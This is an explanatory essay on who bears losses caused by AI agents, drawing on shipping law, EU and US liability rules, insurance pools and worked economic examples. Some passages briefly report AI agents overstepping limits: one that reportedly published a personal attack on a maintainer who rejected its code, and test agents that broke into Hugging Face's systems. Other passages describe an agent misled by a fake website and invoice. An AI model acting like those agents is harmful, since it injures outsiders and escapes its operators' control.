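Replaying every step of a long run takes a lot of computation, so researchers have tested whether a language model can find the cause of a failure by reading the log. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025), Zhang, Yin and colleagues collected failure logs from 127 systems in which several AI agents worked together. People marked the agent responsible for each failure and the step at which it made the *decisive error*, the earliest mistake that, if corrected, would have made the run succeed.

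The researchers tried three ways of finding the same answers automatically. A model read the whole log at once, went through it step by step, or repeatedly halved it to narrow down where the error lay. The highest accuracy was 53.5% for naming the responsible agent and 14.2% for naming the step. Some methods did worse than random guessing. Reading the whole log at once worked better for finding the agent, and going step by step worked better for finding the step.

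In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025), Cemri, Pan and colleagues identified 14 kinds of failure by closely studying 150 runs, then used the list to label more than 1,600 runs from seven popular systems. The kinds fall into three groups: poor system design, agents working at cross purposes, and inadequate checking of the finished work. Human experts applied the list consistently, with an agreement score of 0.88 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

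Both papers date from 2025, and today's much stronger models would probably locate errors more accurately than 14.2% of the time. Even then, locating an error would not show how to divide a loss between companies, because the agents in one system often all belong to the same deployer. If the planning agent went wrong at step 12, the cause may have been the provider's training or the deployer's instructions. Cemri and colleagues' list comes closer to a legal answer, since a deployer usually controls the design of the system and the checks on its work. But a missing check may have let through a mistake that a better model would not have made.

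The definition of a decisive error also gives priority to earlier errors. If the agent misread a date at step 3 and ignored a clear warning at step 9, correcting either might have saved the booking, but only the error at step 3 counts as decisive. Shipping law is more flexible, as the UK Supreme Court accepted in the *Kos* case that a charterer's order need only be one effective cause of a loss.

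The cost of such investigations has led some lawyers to argue against basing liability on fault. In a 2023 paper on collisions, Carey describes Soyer's argument that complex software will make dividing fault between the parties slow and expensive, and nearly impossible if the system has taught itself to behave in ways its designer did not intend. Soyer would impose strict liability for autonomous ships. Medieval sea law had a cruder rule, dividing the damage equally when blame was unclear. For AI agents, the sum at stake should decide how much to spend on investigating fault. Two hundred reruns may be worth paying for after a $1,000,000 loss, but hardly ever in a dispute over one passenger's ticket.

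### Ships' records and agents' logs

None of these methods works without a record of what happened. The Rolls of Oléron, a collection of sea laws from around 1150, relied on the crew's word. When a moving ship struck one at anchor, the moving ship's master and sailors had to swear on the Gospels that they had not done it on purpose. Written records can be just as unreliable, as the *Tasman Pioneer*'s false course and the *Happy Aras*'s false log entries show. An AI agent's explanation of its own mistake is even weaker evidence, because the model writes it afterwards and may give a plausible reason that did not cause the mistake.

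Automatic recording avoids some of this. Many ships carry a *voyage data recorder*, the marine equivalent of an aircraft's black box, and the IMO code applies the international rules on these recorders to all autonomous ships. The code also recommends much fuller records than AI agents usually leave.

| | Autonomous ship under the IMO code | AI agent built on a hosted model |
|---|---|---|
| What the record covers | Enough to reconstruct the ship's operations, including remote commands and automated decisions | Whatever the companies choose or are obliged to log |
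| How long it lasts | At least 30 days | Depends on contracts, company policy and, for some uses, the law |
| Who holds it | The ship's operating company and the remote operations centre | Deployer: instructions, tool use and approvals. Provider: model version and how it ran |
| Protection against tampering | Tamper-proof storage at the centre | Varies |
| Who can ask for it | The ship's national authority and accident investigators | Mainly the parties to a lawsuit, through a court |

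The code also recommends that software be traceable to the companies that developed, deployed and operate it. An autonomous ship should be surveyed again after a major software update that may affect its systems' security or stability. A similar rule for hosted models would at least establish which version was running on the day of a loss, which a deployer may be unable to prove alone.

Even the ship's record is not directly available to the people who lost their goods, since the code gives access only to public authorities. Carey therefore prefers to place the burden of proof on the carrier, which will have the voyage data and the readings from sensors in the hold. The argument is stronger for AI agents, because a passenger with a wrong ticket has only a confirmation email, while the travel company and the model provider each hold part of the explanation. The travel company should have to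 prove to the passenger that it prepared the agent properly. Between the two companies, the provider should have to prove which version of the model ran and with what settings, and the travel company should have to prove what instructions and data the model received.

This works only if the records still exist when someone complains. A minimum of 30 days may be enough for a ship, because the crew will usually notice a grounding right away. A passenger whose agent books the wrong day in March for a flight in June may not notice until reaching the airport, when a 30-day log would be gone. The travel company should keep the record until some time after the flight, and its contract should require the provider to do the same.

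## Claims by injured outsiders and current AI liability law

When an AI agent floods a small hotel's website with requests, the hotel is not bound by the contracts that divide losses among the companies behind the agent. The Inter-Club percentages bind only the shipowners and charterers that adopt them, and a model provider's liability cap of one year's fees binds only its customers. If the law gives the hotel a claim, it can sue for its whole loss, and the companies can then use their contracts to divide the bill. Shipping law settled most questions about outsiders' claims long ago, often by statute. For AI agents, the answers still vary by country and kind of harm.

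### Collisions and oil spills

Under the Collision Convention of 1910, two ships that are both at fault for a collision share the damage in proportion to their fault, or equally if a court cannot establish the proportions. Each ship is liable to the owners of damaged cargo only for its own share. For death and injury, each ship is liable for the full amount and can then claim contribution from the other.

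The United States never joined the convention. Its courts also divide the loss by fault, but they let an innocent cargo owner recover the full loss from the ship that was not carrying the cargo. Suppose ship A sinks with $1,000,000 of cargo after colliding with ship B, and both crews were equally careless. Under the convention, the cargo owners recover $500,000 from B and nothing from A, which the navigational fault exception protects. In the United States they recover $1,000,000 from B, and B then recovers $500,000 from A, so A pays indirectly for the error that the exception excuses.

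Carriers responded with a "both-to-blame" clause, which required their own cargo owners to refund that $500,000. In 1952 the US Supreme Court refused to enforce such a clause in a bill of lading. A deployer's disclaimer could also fail to protect it. If the travel company's terms excuse it from its agent's errors, a passenger might sue the model provider instead, and the provider might then claim a contribution from the travel company. Many legal systems would block the provider's claim, because they allow contribution only from a party the victim could have sued. A court need not follow that rule, since maritime law allows such claims.

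The US Oil Pollution Act of 1990 makes a ship's "responsible party" strictly liable for the clean-up and for other people's losses, and defines that party as anyone "owning, operating, or demise chartering the vessel". Several companies can fit the definition at once, and each is liable for the whole amount up to a statutory limit. They may agree to indemnify one another, but they cannot transfer the liability itself. A responsible party can avoid liability by proving that an unconnected third party was the sole cause of the spill, but it cannot use this defence to blame its own contractor.

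The list includes an ordinary time charterer only if it operates the ship, so the law reached the owner of the *Athos I* and not its charterers. Because the list identifies parties by their relationship to the ship, outsiders can usually identify them without first establishing each party's part in the accident, which may take years. A similar list for AI agents could name the model provider, the deployer and the operator, but it would be harder to apply because no public register records who runs an agent.

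### Limited liability and compulsory insurance

In return for these duties, most maritime countries let shipowners limit their total liability for one accident, under conventions that tie the limit to the ship's size. Under the limits in force since 2015, a 20,000-ton ship's limit for property claims is about 12.4 million Special Drawing Rights (an International Monetary Fund unit), or roughly $17 million. If valid property claims total $51 million, each claimant receives about a third of its claim. Charterers, managers and operators can use the same limit. They and shipowners lose it only if they personally caused the loss and either intended it or acted recklessly, knowing that such a loss would probably result.

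The older American statute caps the owner's liability at the value of the ship after the accident. When the owner of the *Titanic* invoked it, the surviving lifeboats and the prepaid fares and freight came to about $92,000, against claims of some $16 million. The owner eventually settled for $664,000. A limit on an AI company's liability to outsiders would need to be high enough to cover a serious accident, and it should not shrink as the damage grows. Otherwise it would shift the risk of ruin from the company to its victims.

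A liability limit helps victims only if someone can pay up to it. People harmed by a tanker's oil can therefore claim directly against its compulsory insurer. For many other claims, shipowners rely on their mutual insurance clubs, whose rules traditionally require a member to pay the victim before the club reimburses it. In 1990 the House of Lords enforced this "pay to be paid" rule against claimants whose shipowners had become insolvent, so they recovered nothing from the clubs. Parliament has since removed the rule in Britain for death and injury claims but not for most other marine claims. When US pollution law required guarantees that victims could enforce directly, the clubs declined to provide them, and specialist companies took the business.

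### Extending a carrier's protection to its subcontractors

A company may also try to protect its suppliers through its customer terms. The *Starsin*'s bills of lading, for example, contained a Himalaya clause that covered the shipowner.

The Hague Rules did not allow the clause to remove all of the shipowner's liability, so the House of Lords left the shipowner with only the defences the Rules give a carrier, which do not excuse negligent stowage.

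This did not help most of the cargo owners. Under English law, people can sue in negligence for damage to goods only if they owned the goods, or had a right to possess them, when the damage happened. The damage began early in the voyage, when only one of the four firms had title. The others had bought timber that was already deteriorating, and could claim only against CPS, the insolvent charterer.

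Suppose the travel company's terms state that its suppliers are not liable to passengers. A court that followed the *Starsin* would let the model provider rely on this clause, but only as far as the law lets the travel company exclude its own liability. Consumer law in many countries limits such exclusions, particularly for injury. The hotel is in a better position than the passengers here because it never accepted the terms, but it would have difficulty showing that anyone owed it a legal duty.

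### Blaming the software

Companies have tried to avoid liability by arguing that the AI acted for itself. After a death in his family, Jake Moffatt bought tickets from Air Canada, whose website chatbot had told him he could claim the reduced bereavement fare afterwards. Air Canada refused the refund because its written policy did not allow this. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a British Columbia small-claims tribunal rejected what it took to be the airline's argument that the chatbot was a separate legal entity. It held the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation and awarded Moffatt about C$812, including interest and fees. The decision does not bind other courts, and Moffatt was a customer, not an outsider. It also left open what Air Canada could recover from any supplier of the chatbot.

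According to Schneier's *AI and Liability* (2026), a German court held Google liable in June 2026 for its AI search summaries and rejected the defence that users can check the answers for themselves.

California's statute AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, applies to anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly caused harm. *Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) explains that these defendants cannot use the system's autonomy as a defence in itself. They can still dispute causation and foreseeability, or show that somebody else was at fault. The travel company and its provider therefore cannot defend themselves by blaming the model, but each can still blame the other.

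One of Yao's examples involves a true outsider, a volunteer who maintains a software project. In February 2026 he rejected a code contribution from an autonomous agent, which reportedly then wrote and published a personal attack on him. Its operator had given it wide freedom to blog and had not reviewed the post. Yao would use the log to ask where the agent departed from the work its operator had authorised. If a court decided the post fell outside that work, the operator could argue that it was not responsible. The counterargument is that someone who lets an agent publish without review has authorised the risk.

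### American rulings on developers

US courts have mostly decided whether claims against developers can proceed, not who finally pays. The most important early ruling came from a federal court in Florida in May 2025, in a mother's suit against the chatbot company Character Technologies over her son's death. The judge let her claims proceed, reasoning that the app could count as a product where its design was at fault. The judge also allowed a claim against Google as a component maker, because the mother alleged that the chatbot incorporated Google's technology. The companies agreed to settle in January 2026, so no higher court has reviewed the reasoning. If other courts adopt it, a model provider could be liable to people harmed through another company's agent.

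Afroze cites *Mobley v. Workday* (2024) to show that the maker of hiring software can be directly liable for discrimination against job applicants, who have no contract with it, but the ruling only allowed the claim to continue. SafeRent, which sold software for screening tenants, paid $2.3 million to settle a similar claim by rental applicants whom landlords had turned down.

OpenAI faces a harder kind of claim over a mass shooting at Florida State University in April 2025. The company has asked a federal court to dismiss a suit alleging that ChatGPT encouraged the attack, arguing that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn (Law360, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). A widow who claims that ChatGPT helped the gunman plan the attack told the court that constitutional free speech protection does not shield OpenAI (Law360, *Widow Says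 Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*). The court had not ruled when Law360 published these reports in September and October 2026.

The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, has considered agents more directly. Techdirt reported in August 2026 that the court had ruled that under the federal hacking law a person, not the agent, does the "accessing". It is hard to decide which person. *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) adds that the hacking law requires proof of intent. It quotes the law professor Gabriel Weil, who warns that an agent could do things that would be crimes if a human did them, with nobody liable.

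Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent prefers liability law to new safety rules. Several bills would change that law. Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy would make developers liable if they fail to put reasonable limits on their models' hacking abilities. A draft by Representative Lori Trahan would make developers liable for harm even if they took reasonable care. Both were still proposals in October 2026. According to *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim*, Colorado's 2026 law on automated decisions divides liability for discrimination between developers and deployers based on their relative fault.

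### Strict liability in the European Union

The European Union's Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), gives some injured outsiders a clearer route to compensation. It covers products that companies put on the market or into service after 8 December 2026, and it expressly includes software. An injured person must prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but need not prove carelessness. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect.

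The list of liable parties resembles the one for oil spills. It includes the manufacturer and the maker of any defective component built into the product. A company also counts as a manufacturer if it puts its own brand on somebody else's product or develops one for its own use. If the travel company builds its agent on a provider's model, the travel company is probably the manufacturer and the provider the maker of a component. A victim can hold each liable for the full amount.

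This departs from the *Angliss* rule, under which a carrier is not liable for a shipbuilder's hidden fault. The travel company would be liable for damage from a defective model even if it had chosen a reputable provider and tested the model carefully. The provider can avoid liability if the fault lies in the agent's design or in the instructions the travel company gave the provider. A defendant can also plead that no one could have discovered the defect given the state of scientific and technical knowledge, which is a stricter test than whether one careful company could have found it.

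Under the directive, liability for later changes depends on who controls the product. A manufacturer can normally defend itself by showing that the defect probably arose after the product went on sale. It loses this defence if the defect came from a software update, or from the lack of an update needed for safety, while the software was still within its control. The provider of a hosted model can change it at any time, so that control may last as long as the service. A company outside the manufacturer's control that substantially modifies a product and puts it back into use becomes a manufacturer itself, but is not liable for defects in the parts it left unchanged. The directive does not apply to free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity, but a business that sells an agent built on such software is still a manufacturer.

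If a defect and a third party's act, such as an attack using hostile text, together cause the damage, the company remains fully liable to the victim. But an attack that no reasonable design would have stopped may show that there was no defect.

Companies cannot exclude or cap this liability towards the injured person. In many cases they can still exclude or cap what they owe each other, since the directive leaves claims for reimbursement to national law. The travel company might pay injured people in full but recover from its provider only up to the cap in their contract.

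The rules on evidence help when logs are missing. Once a claimant shows that a claim is plausible, the court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence. If the defendant refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court can also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely. But a company must disclose only evidence it still has, and claimants normally have three years to sue after learning what happened and who was responsible.

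### Losses that the directive leaves out

The directive covers only certain kinds of damage, and only when a human being suffers it. The following table applies the directive's list of covered damage to losses the travel company's agent might cause, assuming the agent was defective.

| Loss | Claim under the directive? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A traveller falls ill because the agent deleted an allergy from a meal request | Yes | Personal injury |
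| The agent destroys a traveller's saved visa documents | Yes | Destruction of data that is not for professional use |
| A traveller loses the price of a ticket for the wrong day | No | Purely financial loss |
| A hotel company loses bookings while its website is down | No | The victim is a company, and the loss is financial |
| Thieves use travellers' leaked details to steal money | Probably not | A leak does not destroy or corrupt data, though medically recognised psychological harm would count |

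The hotel, the outsider in most of the examples so far, therefore gains nothing. Most of the likely harm from office and shopping agents is financial, which the directive does not cover. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) makes the same point about companies that sell agents under their own brand, and reports that JPMorgan leaves its agent's losses with the client.

A second EU law, the AI Liability Directive, would have helped with some of these losses. The European Commission proposed it in 2022 for claims based on fault, and withdrew it in 2025. In some cases it would have let courts presume that a defendant's fault had caused an AI system's output, and order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the European Parliament split over the subject on 22 October 2026. Socialist and Green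 members wanted a new liability law, and the centre-right Arba Kokalari replied that the AI Act already provides a full rulebook.

The Socialist MEP Brando Benifei discussed the gaps that the withdrawal had left in an interview for *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026). The programme also covered harm during testing, before a company sells anything. In 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face would have to rely on law other than the Product Liability Directive, which compensates only natural persons and gives manufacturers a defence if they prove that they never placed the product on the market or put it into service. It would not have to choose between a provider, a deployer and an operator, because OpenAI filled all three roles.

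The Product Liability Directive also needs national legislation, which is due by 9 December 2026 (EU Monitor, *Directive 2024/2853*). Germany's new law covers apps, software and AI systems from that day (Nicolas, 2026, *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*). On 4 December, Januschewsky (2026) wrote in *Neue Produkthaftung* that the Austrian government had not yet put a bill before parliament. A directive does not by itself give one private party rights against another, so an Austrian victim might have to rely on the older law until parliament acts.

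### Singapore's reluctance to choose

Singapore has no comparable law. Its strict product liability rules apply to narrow categories such as unsafe consumer goods and do not cover losses from AI. In a discussion paper published in May 2026, most members of IMDA's group thought contract and negligence law could deal with many cases, although victims would struggle to prove their claims. The paper makes no recommendations.

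In 2020 a Singapore court ruled on a dispute over trades made by software. The cryptocurrency exchange Quoine had failed to update its security credentials, so its software lost access to outside prices. A trader's program then sold Ethereum at about 250 times the market rate. The majority upheld the trades. Because the programs followed fixed rules, it considered what the programmer knew when he wrote the trader's program, and he had not known of any mistake. One judge dissented and asked whether a reasonable trader would have recognised the result as an error. The majority's approach suits AI agents badly, because an agent's programmer may never have considered the choice it made, and a company could then benefit from its agent's unpredictability.

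Some members favoured strict liability because it would spare victims from disputes between companies. Others objected that it would treat a company that had tested its agent thoroughly like one that had not, and could make users careless. The paper mentions several compromises, including capping liability, applying strict liability only to high-risk uses, and limiting it to victims one or two steps removed from the agent. The last would more readily protect the cloud company that Alice's agent hacked than the people whose data then leaked.

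### Dividing duties by operation on the road

British law already divides responsibility for self-driving cars by task. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a car that can drive itself needs an authorisation, and an *authorised self-driving entity*, normally the manufacturer or software developer, must answer to the regulator for how it drives. The person in the driving seat, called the *user-in-charge*, is not criminally liable for how the car drives itself, but remains responsible for matters such as insurance, the car's condition and children's seat belts, and must take over when the car issues a valid request to do so. If a journey has no user-in-charge, a licensed operator oversees it.

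This resembles the shipping division between navigation and other duties, but it reverses the navigational fault exception, because the company behind the software is responsible for the driving. The Act mainly concerns regulation and criminal offences. An earlier act, from 2018, covers compensation. It makes the car's insurer pay people injured while the car is driving itself, so a pedestrian does not have to find out whether a sensor, an update or the person in the seat caused the accident. The insurer can then recover the money from whoever was responsible, such as the manufacturer.

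The scheme is not yet fully in force, and in 2025 the government set a target of the second half of 2027 for full implementation. It would transfer best to agents that do one well-defined job. A regulator can compare a car with a careful and competent human driver, but there is no single human benchmark for an agent that may book hotels one day and write software the next. Still, a legislature could copy the user-in-charge's protection. The travel company's staff would then not be at fault for a step the agent took on its own, unless the agent had asked them for a decision and given them enough time to make it.

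### How jurors share out the fault

Where no statute assigns responsibility, an American jury may have to decide each party's percentage of the fault. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim* reports an experiment on what happens to the share that people want to give the AI. The 199 US participants, recruited online, each judged two of four invented cases, which involved a fake kidnapping with a cloned voice, a harmful weight-loss plan, a leaked manuscript and deleted business data.

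The participants first divided 100% of the fault among the victim, the company that deployed the AI, the user and the AI itself. They then learned that an AI cannot legally be at fault and divided the fault again among the other three. Of the 190 participants who passed the checks on both scenarios, 69 (36%) blamed the AI at least once. Participants blamed the AI in 97 of the 389 usable answers. They did so more often when the deployer had contributed to the harm, in 40% of answers for the manuscript and 37% for the deleted data, compared with 16% for the kidnapping and 10% for the diet.

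In 71 of those 97 answers (73%), some of the AI's share moved to the victim or the user when the AI could no longer be blamed. This figure overstates the problem, because many participants had scaled up everyone else's share in proportion. After allowing for that, the researchers still found a shift towards the victim or user in 26 of 95 answers (27%).

Two participants' answers show what the shift could cost. Both began with 10% for the victim, 40% for the deployer, 35% for the user and 15% for the AI. One then moved the whole 15% to the deployer. The other chose 25% for the victim, 30% for the deployer and 45% for the user. Suppose the loss is $100,000 and the user has no money. If each defendant pays only its own share, the victim receives $55,000 from the deployer in the first case and $30,000 in the second. Under joint and several liability, the deployer would pay $90,000 in the first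 case and $75,000 in the second.

The researchers therefore propose joint and several liability for companies and users who deploy or use generative AI carelessly. Jurors who know the rule might invent a little fault so that a rich company has to pay. In the last stage of the experiment, some participants learned such a rule and saw on screen what their percentages would mean in dollars. Ten of their 258 answers crossed the threshold at which the result changed, compared with 3 of 131 in the group without such a rule. The estimated shift in the victim's favour was 3.9 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 7.6). For one rule taken alone, the interval extended to almost 15 points, so the effect could be larger.

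The participants did not deliberate together or hear from lawyers, and the proposal would not have helped in the 23 answers where only the victim's share grew. The experiment also treats the model provider and the deployer as one company, on the ground that two businesses can settle their shares by contract, so it offers no evidence on how jurors would divide fault between them. California's AB 316 would not prevent the shift either, since it restricts what defendants may argue, not where jurors place the blame.

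### Who can pay

A judgment against a small, uninsured deployer may be worth little. Afroze quotes W.R. Berkley's AI exclusion for several kinds of business policy, which applies to any "actual or alleged use, deployment, or development" of AI. Ordinary policies also leave gaps. General liability cover often omits software services, professional cover may omit injuries, and cyber cover usually pays for data breaches but not for an agent's decisions. The hotel's loss could fall outside all three.

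Her remedy is a set of pools modelled on the shipowners' clubs, starting with finance, recruitment and healthcare. AI vendors and the organisations that use their systems would both contribute, and those with better safety practices would contribute less. Membership would be compulsory above a threshold, such as 10,000 employment decisions a year. Victims would claim from the pool without proving fault, and the pool would recover from any member that had broken the pool's rules or hidden a flaw. The pool would bear the first $50 million of a loss, all the pools together the next $450 million, and reinsurers the rest.

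The clubs show that competitors can share very large losses. Twelve of them insure more than 90% of the world's large commercial ships, share individual claims above $10 million, and buy reinsurance for up to $3.1 billion. But their members' ships seldom fail at the same time, while one flaw in a popular model could cause claims in finance, recruitment and healthcare on the same day. Afroze's pools would then have to call on one another when all were short of money. They would also have to abandon the clubs' traditional "pay to be paid" rule to compensate victims directly.

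If AI insurance grows as cyber insurance did, as Abraham and Sharkey expect, commercial insurers might fill the gap without compulsory pools. But cyber insurance took decades to develop, and it mainly protects the businesses that choose to buy it. Cyber insurers have also declined to cover some losses that hit many customers at once. Since 2023, Lloyd's of London has required its standalone cyber policies to exclude the most damaging state-backed attacks.

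The thresholds matter as much to the hotel as the choice between pools and private insurers. Afroze's first three sectors do not include travel, and even if they did, a small travel company would probably fall below any threshold. It would help the hotel more if every business that lets an agent act on outside systems had to carry insurance, and if the hotel could claim directly against the insurer, as the rules for tankers allow. Legislators could require this only if insurers would sell the cover at a price small businesses could afford.

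## One AI agent accident under each rule

One invented accident, worked through each of the shipping rules, makes their results easier to compare.

A freight broker arranges transport for companies with goods to move. One customer, a furniture importer, gives the broker $1,000,000 to pay a haulage firm. The broker's AI agent reads the invoice, looks up the firm's bank account and makes the payment, but the money goes to the wrong account and nobody can get it back.

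The broker might have built the agent on an open-weight model that it downloaded free and runs on its own machines, or on a hosted model that costs $100,000 a year. In both cases the broker is the deployer and an outside firm is the operator. Alternatively, the broker might have bought a finished payment service from a company that trained the model and built the agent. That company is then both provider and deployer, and the broker's staff are the operators.

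The payment could have gone wrong for any of four reasons:

- *Misread invoice.* The invoice was clear, but the model used the account of a former supplier that has since gone bankrupt. Reruns show that it hardly ever makes this mistake.
- *Missing limit.* A fraudster sent a false invoice, and the agent paid it because the deployer had set no limit on payments to new accounts.
- *Unchecked site.* The operator told the agent to take the haulage firm's new bank details from a website that nobody had checked, and approved the payment. The site was a convincing copy with false details.
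- *Unexplained payment.* The logs are incomplete, and investigators cannot find the cause.

### Who pays the customer and who bears the loss

The customer's contract is with the broker, so it claims its money from the broker. The navigational fault exception is the only shipping rule that could defeat this claim. In its ordinary form it would not, because it does not cover careless handling of cargo, and paying out a customer's money is the agent's equivalent of handling cargo. The broker would have to repay the $1,000,000 whatever the cause.

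The table's second column uses a broader exception, which would excuse every error during a task if the broker had prepared the agent properly. The other columns assume that the broker has repaid the customer, and they show which company finally bears the loss. The charter rules treat a self-hosted model like a ship on bareboat charter, a hosted model like one on time charter, and a finished service like a contract of carriage. They also make whoever gives an order responsible for its consequences. The fixed shares come from the hypothetical schedule modelled on the Inter-Club Agreement.

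| Cause | Would a broad exception excuse the broker? | Self-hosted model, both sets of rules | Hosted model, charter rules | Hosted model, fixed shares | Finished service, both sets of rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misread invoice | Yes, customer bears the loss | Broker | Provider | Provider $500,000, broker $500,000 | Seller |
| Missing limit | No | Broker | Broker | Broker | Seller |
| Unchecked site | Yes, customer bears the loss | Operator | Operator | Operator | Broker |
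| Unexplained payment | No | Broker | Broker | Provider $500,000, broker $500,000 | Seller |

A missing limit is a fault in preparation, so even the broad exception would not cover it. Under the *Muncaster Castle* rule, the broker would owe its customer the money even if the seller of a finished service had forgotten the limit. The exception would not help with the unexplained payment either, because a company normally has to prove that an exception applies to its case. To use the exception for the unchecked site, the broker would have to show that it had a sound procedure for checking sites and that the operator ignored it.

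The charter rules and the fixed shares lead to the same result for a self-hosted model, because the provider of a free model usually has no contract under which it could owe the broker a share. They also lead to the same result for a finished service, because the seller bears both the provider's share and the deployer's. The choice between them matters only for a hosted model, when the model makes an isolated error or nobody can find the cause.

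Under a time charter the shipowner pays for its crew's mistakes, so the provider would bear the loss from the misread invoice. The charter rules set no default split for an unexplained loss, so the broker, which has already repaid the customer, cannot recover anything from the provider without evidence.

If reruns showed that the model regularly misread such invoices, the provider of a hosted model would bear the whole loss under both sets of rules. The provider of a downloaded model would be liable only if it knew or should have known of the flaw at release.

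### The hosted model with a $100,000 cap

Standard terms would change the hosted-model results, because they usually cap the provider's liability at one year's fees, which is $100,000 here.

| Cause | Charter rules with the cap | Fixed shares with the cap |
|---|---|---|
| Misread invoice | Provider $100,000, broker $900,000 | Provider $100,000, broker $900,000 |
| Missing limit | Broker $1,000,000 | Broker $1,000,000 |
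| Unchecked site | Operator $1,000,000 | Operator $1,000,000 |
| Unexplained payment | Broker $1,000,000 | Provider $100,000, broker $900,000 |

The cap removes most of the difference between the two sets of rules. The provider may owe less than $100,000, since Anthropic's commercial terms also exclude indirect and consequential loss, and a provider with similar terms could argue that this exclusion covers money its customer repaid to someone else. The operator's contract may also contain a cap, and the broker would then bear whatever the operator did not.

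A cap also affects incentives differently from a small percentage share, a distinction Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan study in *Disappearing Defendants v. Judgment Proof Injurers*. The provider would pay $100,000 for this loss under either a 10% share or the cap. If it found a way to halve the size of such losses, it would pay $50,000 under the 10% share but still $100,000 under the cap.

### What each company would spend on prevention

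Economists judge liability rules partly by the precautions they encourage. In *Economic Analysis of Accident Law*, Shavell (2002) takes the aim to be minimizing the sum of precaution costs and average accident losses. A company should therefore take a precaution only if it prevents more loss than it costs, and it will do so if it bears the losses its own care could prevent.

Suppose the hosted model has a 5% chance each year of misreading an invoice and causing a $1,000,000 loss. A safeguard that costs the provider $20,000 a year would cut the chance to 2%. A check that costs the broker $5,000 a year would cut it by one percentage point, with or without the provider's safeguard.

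| Precautions | Cost | Chance of loss | Average yearly loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 5% | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| Broker's check only | $5,000 | 4% | $40,000 | $45,000 |
| Provider's safeguard only | $20,000 | 2% | $20,000 | $40,000 |
| Both | $25,000 | 1% | $10,000 | $35,000 |

Both precautions are worth buying. The next table compares what each one costs with how much it would reduce the buyer's average liability. Where a company's saving depends on whether the other takes its precaution, the figure is for the case where the other has taken it.

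| Who bears the loss | Saving to provider from $20,000 safeguard | Saving to deployer from $5,000 check | Who invests | Total yearly cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer, if the broker made the check (broad exception) | $0 | $20,000 | Broker | $45,000 |
| Broker (self-hosted model) | $0 | $10,000 | Broker | $45,000 |
| Provider (hosted model, charter rules) | $30,000 | $0 | Provider | $40,000 |
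| Provider and broker equally | $15,000 | $5,000 | Neither gains by investing | $50,000 |
| Provider and broker equally, but a company that alone skipped its precaution pays everything | $35,000 | $15,000 | Both | $35,000 |
| Provider, unless the broker skipped its check | $30,000 | $20,000 | Both | $35,000 |
| Seller (finished service) | $30,000 | $10,000 | Seller buys both | $35,000 |
| Provider up to $100,000, broker the rest | $3,000 | $9,000 | Broker | $45,000 |

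Splitting the loss equally gives the worst result because neither company would bear enough of it to justify investing in prevention. The provider's safeguard would pay for itself only if the provider bore more than two-thirds of the loss, and the broker's check only if the broker bore more than half. Those shares add up to more than 100%, so no fixed split would persuade both companies to invest.

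*Liability for Accidents* (Shavell, 2005) shows that this problem arises generally when companies act separately and their shares of the loss do not depend on how careful they were. *Economic Analysis of Joint and Several Liability* (Kornhauser, 2013) explains that separate shares work better when each company has caused a separate injury, but a single transfer of $1,000,000 cannot be divided that way. The problem does not arise when one company sells a finished service, because that company pays for both precautions and bears the whole loss.

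The hypothetical schedule partly fixes this by making a company pay the whole loss if clear evidence shows that its own neglect caused it. If the broker has made its check but can prove the provider's neglect in only one case out of ten, the provider would pay an average of $22,000 a year without the safeguard and $25,000 with it, including the safeguard's cost, so it would leave the safeguard out. Adding the safeguard saves the provider money only if the broker can prove neglect more than one time in four. That seems achievable if the contract names the safeguard and requires the provider to keep records of it, because the broker then has to show only that the safeguard was missing, rather than find the faulty step in a log.

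A simpler rule would make the provider pay unless the broker skipped its check. Shavell calls this kind of rule strict liability with a defence of contributory negligence. The provider would raise its price by about $30,000 a year to cover the safeguard and the remaining losses. The broker would pay that plus $5,000 for its own check, which is less than the $50,000 a year it would lose on average if it bore every loss and nobody took precautions.

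When parties share one result, each tends to rely on the others' efforts. Holmstrom's *Moral Hazard in Teams* (1982) describes a different remedy for this, a scheme whose payments do not add up to the shared total. Here the broker would repay the customer and the provider would pay another $1,000,000 to somebody else, so that each faced the whole loss. Shavell's *On the Redesign of Accident Liability for the World of Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) proposes damages payable to the state for accidents between self-driving cars. In Shavell's model, ordinary strict liability for manufacturers would tend to leave accident risks unchanged. For AI agents, double payment would give the provider and the broker a shared reason to hide a loss and settle it privately.

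Under the $100,000 cap, the safeguard would reduce the provider's losses by only $3,000 a year. The broker would save $27,000, so it should be willing to pay the provider $20,000 to install the safeguard. Gabison and Xian use this kind of reasoning to argue that companies should divide AI risks by contract, once courts and legislators have made clear who is liable when there is no contract. But a broker on standard terms can rarely order a change to the model, and it may be unable to check that the provider has made it.

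The cap does less damage when one safeguard protects many customers. If the same $20,000 safeguard covered seven similar brokers, a capped provider would save $21,000 and would buy it. The cap still discourages safeguards that cost between $3,000 and $30,000 per customer, although these customers would benefit from them.

A payment limit could reduce losses more than either precaution. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* expresses expected harm as the chance of failure multiplied by the value exposed, the agent's authority and how far the failure spreads before somebody catches it. If the broker required a person to check the account for any payment above $50,000, and that person always caught the error, the average yearly loss would fall from $50,000 to $2,500 without any change to the model. The provider's safeguard would then save only $1,500 and would not be worth buying.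 This supports holding the broker liable for the missing limit under every rule, except when the broker buys a finished service and the seller sets the limits.

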